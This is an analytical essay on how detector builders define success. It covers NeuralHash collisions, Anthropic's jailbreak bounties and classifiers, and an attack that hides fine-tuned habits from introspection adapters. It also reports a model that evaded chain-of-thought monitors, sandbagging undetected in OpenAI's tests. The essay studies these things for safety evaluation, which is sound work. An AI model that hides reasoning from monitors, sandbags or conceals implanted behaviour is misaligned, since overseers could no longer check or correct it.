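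In *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), Schneier wrote that Apple never seemed to have considered how adversaries might use the system as a whole. This was too harsh on Apple's planning for collisions, which the threat model review discusses directly, but fairer on its planning for evasion.

### Why the second check does not stop evasion

In evasion, the opposite of a collision, someone alters a known abuse image until NeuralHash gives it a different code and the system no longer recognises it. The second check reduces false alarms, but it cannot catch these altered images because it examines only photos that NeuralHash has already matched. If NeuralHash catches a share d₁ of altered images and the second hash confirms a share d₂ of those, the two together catch d₁ × d₂, which cannot exceed d₁.

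Schneier quotes early tests of Ygvar's version, which found that NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Apple had said NeuralHash could handle cropping, but its overview mentioned only slight cropping, so the tests may have gone beyond what Apple claimed. Rescorla saw no obvious way to counter evasion except keeping NeuralHash secret, which would have broken the promise that researchers could inspect it.

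Apple's threat model review lists seven security and privacy requirements, including a very low rate of wrongly flagged accounts, but no minimum detection rate. Rescorla thought the design assumed that nobody would seriously try to evade it, since an offender could simply turn off iCloud Photos. Evasion therefore cast more doubt on the system's usefulness than on any figure Apple had published.

### The withdrawal

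Apple postponed the launch, then cancelled the plan in December 2022. The cancellation followed strong criticism over privacy and security, according to Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium, who studied NeuralHash in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026).

Much of the criticism would have applied even if nobody had found a collision. Princeton researchers who had built a similar system warned that a service could swap in a database of other content without its users knowing. Apple had promised to refuse such requests from governments, and to use only codes submitted by organisations in at least two jurisdictions. Rescorla replied that two governments could cooperate. Even a perfect second hash would not have answered that objection. Apple cancelled the system with the narrower dispute about collisions still unresolved.

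### Collisions among faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often unaltered photos get the same NeuralHash code by accident, which is called a collision. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and computed codes for 202,599 photos of celebrities and the same number of photos without people. If every 96-bit code were equally likely, the first collision would be expected after about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) photos. Among the faces, it came after about 70,000 photos. They found 12 collisions between different faces and none among the photos without people. When they blurred the faces heavily, the number of collisions rose to 270.

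Faces collide more often because NeuralHash gives them less varied codes. In a good hash, each digit is 1 about half the time and is independent of the others. For faces, 30 of the 96 digits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many pairs of digits tended to agree or disagree. The researchers estimate that the code separated faces only as well as an ideal code of about 31 digits. The collection also contained at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and NeuralHash failed to produce matching codes for about two-thirds of them. The researchers counted only exact matches. A looser rule would have caught more copies but caused more false alarms.

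They describe their work as the first to find exact accidental collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer had reported two in a public collection of images in 2021. They conclude that large-scale use would probably flag a substantial number of innocent users. Their results do not establish this, because they compared photos with one another, whereas Apple would have compared them with a database and waited for about 30 matches before flagging an account.

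The 12 collisions occurred among some 20 billion pairs of photos, or about one in 1.7 billion. If the database held 100,000 pictures of similar faces (an invented figure), a new photo of a face would have roughly a 1 in 17,000 chance of a false match, nearly 60 times the rate Apple assumed. But someone with 10,000 such photos would expect about 0.6 false matches, far below the threshold of 30. Reaching 30 would be extremely unlikely unless the errors clustered, which is possible because people photograph the same faces repeatedly. The researchers did not measure clustering, and they acknowledge that the threshold and later checks could substantially reduce false alarms. They also could not test real abuse images, which may behave differently from celebrity portraits.

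Apple did not dispute the findings this time. It told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all of their results and was looking for solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed. Apple installed a new version on Macs around the end of 2023. That version produced more than 1,000 collisions among the heavily blurred faces. Green had predicted that a later version would also have collisions, though Apple had cancelled its scanning plan by the time this one appeared.

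## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025–2026: the builder defines a successful attack

Apple kept its second check where outsiders couldn't attack it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, invited hundreds of people to attack a new detector, described its design to them and paid those who got partway through. But Anthropic also chose the questions, ran the grader and decided what counted as success.

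### What the classifiers do

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and people use jailbreaks to get round that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds a further barrier: two language models that check each conversation. One checks the user's request. The other scores Claude's answer for harmfulness as Claude writes it, and stops the answer if the score passes a cut-off.

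The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and repeat the process.

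### What "universal" means

Anthropic's main claim for the classifiers is about universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues define these as methods that reliably get past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and extract detailed harmful information. A method that gets only one forbidden answer does not qualify, however harmful that answer is.

They justify this strict bar by arguing that making such a weapon takes many steps. Someone without training cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, needs help with most of the steps, and needs specifics that general knowledge doesn't supply. They imagine a process of N steps in which the person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They stress that this is only an illustration, and that it treats the steps as independent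 and equally hard.

By the same arithmetic, a trained chemist who is stuck on only two steps would get both answers 36% of the time (0.6²), which is less reassuring. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker can also switch jailbreaks between questions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed by the choice of goal and thought that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown "concerning gaps". The strict bar makes sense for the adversary the researchers had in mind, a novice who needs the whole recipe, but passing it is weak evidence that the classifiers would stop experts who need less.

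### The first bounty programme

Anthropic had used the word "universal" before the tests began. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks". HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for companies, and Techzine dates the start of Anthropic's to August 2024.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 actively participated, spending about 4,720 hours in total. Because the 90% confidence interval for the hours runs from 3,242 to 7,417, they claim only "over 3,000". The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

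To grade the answers, the researchers put the same questions to a model without safeguards and listed the key points in its replies. A language model scored each participant's answers against the list. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could try once more after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

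The version that withstood these attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then built a practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but in the paper they tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The paper's best evidence of robustness and of practicality comes from different detectors. The abstract distinguishes the two detectors but omits the first one's 44% refusal rate.

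One report did at first appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that a fault in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. They blamed the fault and did not count the report. This was reasonable as a judgment of the classifier, which had worked, but the abstract makes a claim about a "classifier-guarded" model, and the model under attack had released the text. When Cylance's malware model failed, the company defended itself by pointing to the rest of the product. The researchers did the reverse, pointing to the classifier when the surrounding software failed. They disclosed the episode in a footnote, and Anthropic's 2026 paper on the next version warns that such bugs can create effective jailbreaks.

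### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025 with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that announced it, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. On the third day, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

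According to Anthropic, nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The company ruled that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called a second jailbreak borderline because the participant supplied parts of the last answer and made substantial changes for some other questions. It ruled that the other two did not meet the criteria in the contest guidelines, although both participants obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. It paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

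Anthropic had offered separate prizes before anyone finished, so it did not invent the distinction to explain away a defeat. But outsiders cannot check its decisions to reject the last two jailbreaks, because it gave no specific reasons for them.

Accounts also differed on who had passed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported on the opening day that a fault in the interface had let people advance without jailbreaking the model, including Pliny the Liberator, a prolific jailbreaker. The same day, the news site TestingCatalog posted that it had passed all eight levels, and its article *Claude AI's new safeguard* (2025) reproduces the post. This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that nobody passed all eight until the sixth day, unless the site got through because of the fault. Anthropic's account of the results discusses errors in the grader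 but not the fault in the interface. Anthropic would be right to leave out anyone who advanced through the fault, since they had not obtained a forbidden answer, whereas participants in the earlier bounty had received harmful text.

### Errors by the grader

Claude graded the public challenge by comparing each answer with one from an unguarded model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. Most people affected ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth. The errors therefore probably didn't change the number of finishers, though someone stuck on the fourth question might have given up.

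In the first bounty, grading errors seem to have favoured the attackers. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's answers. They had also given participants feedback that a real criminal would lack. A company that runs its own grader therefore does not necessarily bias it in its own favour, but only the company can tell which side the grader favours.

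### The same results under three measures

| Test | At least one forbidden answer | Every question answered | One method for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, ten questions, at half detail | More than 30 reports | Yes, if all participants' reports are pooled | None |
| Public challenge, eight questions | 339 people | 4 people | 1 person, plus 1 borderline |

In the first bounty, four reports contained answers to the hardest question and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. Participants could have pooled their results to get an answer to every question, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

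Anthropic's chart shows that all 339 participants in the public challenge passed the first level. The company apparently did not count anyone who failed there, so the figure cannot give a success rate. The first question, which Willison reproduced, asked about precautionary procedures, so an answer may not have been very dangerous. Still, depending on the definition of a successful attack, a newspaper or Anthropic could accurately have said either that hundreds of people had got past the classifiers or that one had.

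### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers checked requests and answers separately, which was a weakness because an answer can look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a classifier that considers both together. To save compute, a lightweight test of Claude's internal activity screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

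The researchers again ran a bounty with eight questions. Their main measure was the "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
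| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because attackers sent the final version far fewer queries. At the earlier generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of

4 × 198,000 / 695,000 ≈ 1.14

attacks that answered all eight questions. If such discoveries happen independently, the chance of finding none is e^(−1.14), or about 32%, even if the new version is no better than the old one. The chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability is about 12%. The final version may well be stronger, but these counts alone don't establish it.

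The figures also come from different tests. Before testing the last two versions, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some questions. They also "clarified" the definition of a universal jailbreak to stress detailed, actionable answers. Some of the changes helped attackers, who received sample questions and the points a good answer should contain. The researchers documented all the changes in an appendix.

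Cunningham and colleagues report a more serious exception to the zero for the two-stage version in a footnote: expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, leaves this out. It mentions one universal jailbreak in a bounty on the first classifiers, presumably the one from the public challenge, and omits the four in the table. Its statement that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new system is consistent with the paper, which reports none for the final version. But someone who read only the summary would think universal jailbreaks were much rarer than the company's researchers had found.

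### A definition with several wordings

Anthropic has described universal jailbreaks differently from one document to the next. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later contest, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. Anthropic followed it with a standing programme, and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the rules.

| Document | How much a universal jailbreak must cover |
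|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | "the vast majority of queries" in a domain |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | All eight questions |
| Bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "many topics" |
| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | "a majority of target queries" |
| Standing bounty, March 2026 | "a wide range of prompts and scenarios" |

The researchers changed the wording of their definition more than the test they applied. For the first bounty, the public challenge and the successor, they declared a universal jailbreak only if one method got answers to every question. This was stricter than the definition in the first paper, under which nine answers out of ten might have been enough, but they applied it consistently and never tightened it to exclude a particular attack. The title of the first paper also limits Anthropic's claim to a defence against universal jailbreaks. In the dispute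 over CylancePROTECT, by contrast, Cylance denied that the bypass was universal without defining the word.

The looser "majority" wording, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the first paper, probably by oversight, still affects which attacks count as universal jailbreaks. If an attack needs to get answers to only a majority of the questions, with half the detail, then the nine reports with answers to more than six of the ten questions in the first bounty count. So does the one high-risk vulnerability in the final 2026 version, which produced answers to six or seven of eight questions. The claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for that version depends on requiring all eight answers, which the paper's own definition does not.

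### Who can question a ruling

Under the rules of March 2026, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that answers a set of harmful questions about biology. The company decides whether an attack qualifies by its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal grading scheme. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak they found without Anthropic's permission, even if the jailbreak has since been fixed.

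Anthropic has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since a published one could help someone make a weapon, but secrecy also prevents a participant who disagrees with a ruling from showing anyone the evidence. By contrast, Carlini could publish the code that broke Sabre, and Fort could print the faulty lines of an attack on his defence. Anthropic could allow some checking without publishing anything dangerous. For instance, an outside evaluator working inside the company could regrade a random sample of rejected reports.

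### Attackers outside the contests

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced in February 2026 that it had developed a fully automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, and that it believed this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had warned in the 2025 post that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, and had recommended using other defences too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues thank the institute for attacking various versions of the system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute says that his team found attacks on the classifiers, reported them and worked with Anthropic to fix them.

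FAR.AI has since run a test using its own published standard, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

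This is useful support for Anthropic because the company did not set the standard. But FAR.AI calls the test a floor because it used known techniques and did not design an adaptive attack for each model. An attacker as skilled as the UK AISI team might have done better. A small difference in how a successful attack is defined can also change the result. The high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final 2026 version would narrowly miss FAR.AI's bar with six answers out of eight, which is exactly three quarters, and would meet it with seven. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether it was six or seven.

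### A narrow jailbreak and a government ban

In June 2026 the US government acted on a jailbreak that would not have counted as a successful attack under Anthropic's measure. Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using that model and a less restricted one, Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". The full text, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), describes the government's evidence as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

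Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards, and the model then found several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that other available models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to the security executive Katie Moussouris, who told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials also accused the company of releasing the model without waiting for a planned government review body.

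The ban on Fable 5 ended after about two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. The 99% figure comes from retesting only the old attack.

Amazon's finding would have scored zero on the strict bar alone, and Anthropic evidently saw that governments wanted more than that. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was developing a shared standard for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, assessors would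 give each jailbreak from zero to three points for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works on, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone could discover it.

On this scale, a narrow jailbreak could still be rated serious. Amazon's jailbreak would probably score zero for added capability if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work. The proposal measures added capability against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak could be serious in 2026 and trivial in 2028. The Forum is inviting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

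## Detectors of hidden behaviour in language models, 2026: an unstated threat model

Anthropic's classifiers check the exchanges between a user and a model. Other detectors look for behaviours that a model learned in training, such as writing faulty code only when a prompt contains a particular word. These behaviours often come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary testing may miss them because testers never try a prompt that triggers them.

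In 2026 a second team broke one of these detectors, and it turned out that the builders had been thinking of a different adversary.

### How introspection adapters work

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models describe their own hidden habits. They fine-tuned nearly 700 copies of a base model, Llama 3.3 70B in most experiments, to give each a habit they had chosen. One copy mentioned tidal pools in every context, and another played down fire risks.

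They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any of the copies. If M is the base model, Δᵢ the change that gave copy i its habit, and A the adapter, the training looks for the A that minimises

the average of −log p(correct description | question, M + Δᵢ + A)

over all the copies and a range of general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. The quantity is large when a copy gives the correct description a low probability. A second stage of training taught the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones. Because one adapter has to work for every copy, the researchers hoped that it would also work on a model whose habit nobody knew.

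They tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models. A team that included three of the same researchers had given these models worrying habits and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The researchers also made nine models to simulate an attack on a fine-tuning service, in which a customer covertly trains a model to comply with encrypted harmful requests. For these models, at least one of five guesses was right 57.8% of the time.

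Neither figure accounts for false alarms. An agent that makes ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still score a success. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the false positive rate is high, and that models without the trained habits tend to report them anyway. They also tested two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and that ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, these models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models that did not sandbag also did so in 15.8% of theirs. One such answer is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, favouring it by only about 2 to 1. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned models for comparison.

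The adapter can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested it on seven habits implanted in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the habit and the fine-tuning. Where it was near zero, more than 95% of the reports described a habit the model did not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński were promoting a rival method, and the adapter might have done better on a larger model, as it did in the original experiments. But their results fit the weaknesses that Shenoy and colleagues had already described.

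### Two scenarios

In June 2026, Merrill and zekem reported in *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)* that someone who controls a model's weights can make the adapter miss a hidden habit without changing the model's behaviour. They imagined a clinic that obtains a model for interviewing patients from a dishonest supplier, which has trained the model to steer patients towards symptoms that its own drugs treat. The clinic checks the model with the adapter, but the supplier has had complete control of the weights and can alter them beforehand so that the adapter misses the habit.

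The attackers asked Keshav Shenoy, the paper's first author, what he thought. They report that his team had imagined a company, such as Anthropic, that offers fine-tuning as a service. A dishonest customer sends in training data, and the company trains the model and then runs the adapter on it. The attack is impossible in this scenario because the customer never touches the weights.

| | The clinic | The fine-tuning service |
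|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Supplier of the model | Customer |
| What the adversary controls | The finished weights | The training data |
| Who runs the adapter | The clinic | The company that trained the model |
| Does the attack apply? | Yes | No |

Each side is right about its own scenario. The supplier is the more powerful adversary, since it can choose the training data as well as alter the result. If m is the adapter's detection rate, then

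min of m over the supplier's attacks ≤ min of m over the customer's attacks.

A guarantee against the supplier would therefore also hold against the customer, but the reverse might not be true. The attack lowers the left side of the inequality and gives no information about the right. Until someone specifies the adversary, calling the adapter "robust" could refer to either side.

Merrill and zekem concede that their attack fails in Shenoy's scenario, and they see the misunderstanding as typical of research on auditing models. They recommend that builders write down when an adversary can act, what the adversary can touch, and whether it knows about the check and can adapt to it.

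### Whether the paper had stated its assumption

The main text of *Introspection Adapters* has no section on the threat model and does not state that the auditor must be able to trust the weights, though it strongly hints at this. The only attack it tests by name, which the abstract also mentions, is on a fine-tuning service. In their blog post about the paper, Shenoy and colleagues mention adversaries who might plant harmful examples in training data, and they recommend the method for frontier models, whose weights companies usually keep private. So Shenoy did not invent the scenario as an excuse after the attack.

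However, giving one example of an adversary does not rule out others. The paper recommends adapters for auditing fine-tuned models in general, and most of its experiments use a model that anyone can download, alter and pass on. Someone in the clinic's position could reasonably have thought the method was meant for them. The paper can fairly be criticised for not stating its assumption, which would have taken one sentence. Ensemble Everything Everywhere set the limit on an attacker's changes in advance, so both sides could agree that an attack had exceeded it.

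Shenoy and colleagues never claimed that the adapter was robust against every adversary. They reported how often it found implanted habits in particular collections of models. The attack does not make those figures wrong, but it shows that they do not apply to a supplier who expects the model to be checked.

The figures also establish little about a customer who expects the adapter. The nine models in the fine-tuning test were made with a procedure that other researchers had published in 2024, before the adapters existed, so it was not an adaptive attack. If the builders rule the supplier out of scope, their claim about customers is reasonable, but it still needs to be tested by a customer who knows about the adapter.

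### Whether a model deceived or erred

Shenoy and colleagues knew which habit they had tried to implant in each model, but builders of deception detectors often can't be sure that their test cases contain any deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. A false statement is not enough, because the model may be mistaken.

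A model that answers wrongly may also be acting on reflex. Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, discuss a model that earlier researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever the user was called Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum that plays dead has no plan to mislead.

Role-play causes a similar problem. In one published test of honesty, the model plays a guard who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The test would label this dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation.

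When the researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its false answers were honest. They attribute a belief to a model when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and they accept that several beliefs may fit the same behaviour. Some disputes about labels may therefore have no correct answer.

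This uncertainty lets a builder argue that a conversation the detector missed wasn't deceptive after all, which the builder of a malware scanner can rarely argue about a missed file. Suppose an attacker presents 100 deceptive conversations and the detector flags 60. The builder reviews the 40 it missed and argues that in 20 of them the model was mistaken or playing a role. The detection rate rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, although the detector hasn't changed. If the builder had reviewed the 60 successes just as strictly and thrown out half of those too, the rate would have been 30 out of 50, which is still 60%. Each ruling might be defensible, but reviewing only the failures biases the result. A builder can avoid this by giving all the conversations to reviewers who don't know which ones the detector flagged.

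Builders who object to a test's labels may well be right. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that researchers use to test lie detectors. For most of them, they found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, which makes both a detector's failures and its successes on those models hard to interpret.

The three researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 new models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model reasoned that the user was a woman and used feminine grammar in a French translation, then denied having any information about the user's gender. Three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied because a prompt had told them to. Balanced accuracy averages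 the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the detector passes, so guessing would score about 0.5.

An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the lies. Cooney and colleagues admit that the method is circular. To prove that a model lied, a tester needs some way of detecting the lie, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect.

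Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the released code that set the cut-off for an earlier detector. Its builders had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. After Cooney and colleagues corrected the discrepancy, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The correction had nothing to do with labels, so anyone with the code can check it without first deciding what counts as deception.

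*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to make labels less dependent on judgement. The researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and keep the question only if the answer never changes. They add a hint that favours a different answer, and if the model switches, they label its answer deceptive. Smith and colleagues' objection still applies, because the hint may have persuaded the model. But a builder who has accepted such a rule before the test can't easily reject individual labels afterwards. The builder would have to argue against the whole rule, including the cases where it favoured the detector.

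### OpenAI lowers its own claim

Cooney and colleagues could confirm their models' lies because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. AI companies also monitor their models using this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, typically by having another model flag signs of misbehaviour in it. The monitor is less useful if the monitored model leaves out incriminating reasoning.

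OpenAI had been cautious but hopeful about this kind of monitoring. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile", and the company credited such monitoring with helping to reduce misbehaviour. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that its models struggled to control their written reasoning, and presented this as good news for monitoring. A model that cannot control its written reasoning will find it harder to hide anything from a monitor.

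OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes get past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The news site Forkast reports that the score for control over written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

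OpenAI attacked its own detector and published the result on the day it released the product. It concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, rather than keeping its reassuring message from earlier in the year or dismissing the tests as unrealistic. It noted that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Lakatos distinguished this kind of open retreat to a narrower claim from monster-barring. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* praises the company's statements but argues that they seem to play down how much monitorability has been lost.

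The loss apparently came from a change in the model, not the monitor. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional. A company that builds both the model and its monitor can therefore weaken the monitor without changing it, and a detection rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

### Whether reliance shrank with the claim

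OpenAI now describes the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main protection against misbehaviour, and monitoring as "an additional layer". Yet it has extended monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power, and it monitors all of the model's internal work.

Using a weaker detector more often can make sense, because it may still catch a model that doesn't try to hide. OpenAI's reliance on monitoring is better measured by how much of its case for releasing Astra would fail if the monitor failed. It is unclear whether that reliance has decreased.

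Part of its evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a model misbehaves b times and the monitor catches a share d of those incidents, the expected number of correct flags is

b × d.

Half as many flags could mean that Astra misbehaved half as often, or that it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught half as much. OpenAI's own findings make the second explanation harder to dismiss if the flags depended on written reasoning, but the overview does not say how much they did. OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment, including a new suite of evaluations, so its case doesn't rest on this count alone. To the extent that its case does rest on the count, the main protection depends on the layer that OpenAI now describes as additional.

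The company could depend less on written reasoning if it had other ways to check alignment, and the overview says these are important to develop. Introspection adapters and lie detectors are candidates, but on the evidence so far, neither is reliable enough to replace written reasoning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability with detailed technical specifications, according to Fortune (2026). Such a standard could set the test and the minimum score before a company trains its next model. OpenAI's overview reports that monitorability has fallen, but gives no level below which the company would refuse to release a model.

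## Forensic experts and JPMorgan's model reviewers: separate roles, shared loyalties

OpenAI attacked its own monitors and chose to publish an unflattering result. If an employee had toned the result down first, the change would probably have left no public trace. Most of the earlier disputes were between strangers, and each side could publish its case. But an internal reviewer can soften a finding by calling a serious fault minor, or by approving a system on a condition that nobody enforces, and outsiders see only the approval.

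Evidence from outside AI fills part of this gap. Psychologists have randomly assigned professionals to one side of a dispute and measured how their judgements changed. JPMorgan Chase's large losses in 2012 led investigators to obtain and describe its internal correspondence about a risk model.

### Forensic experts hired by one side

US courts often ask forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a sex offender is to offend again. The prosecution or the defence usually hires the expert, so lawyers can pick someone who already leans their way. This makes it hard to tell, when opposing experts disagree in a real case, whether being hired changed anyone's opinion.

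In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to sides at random, so lawyers did not choose them. They offered 118 experienced experts a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The published results cover 108 of them. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all of them read the same files on four real offenders.

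The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The Static-99R is based mostly on facts, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires more judgement, such as deciding how much the offender lacks remorse.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the probability that a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert is

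Φ(0.85 / √2) ≈ 0.73,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without bias it would be 0.5. The effect was much larger on the more subjective instrument, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports.

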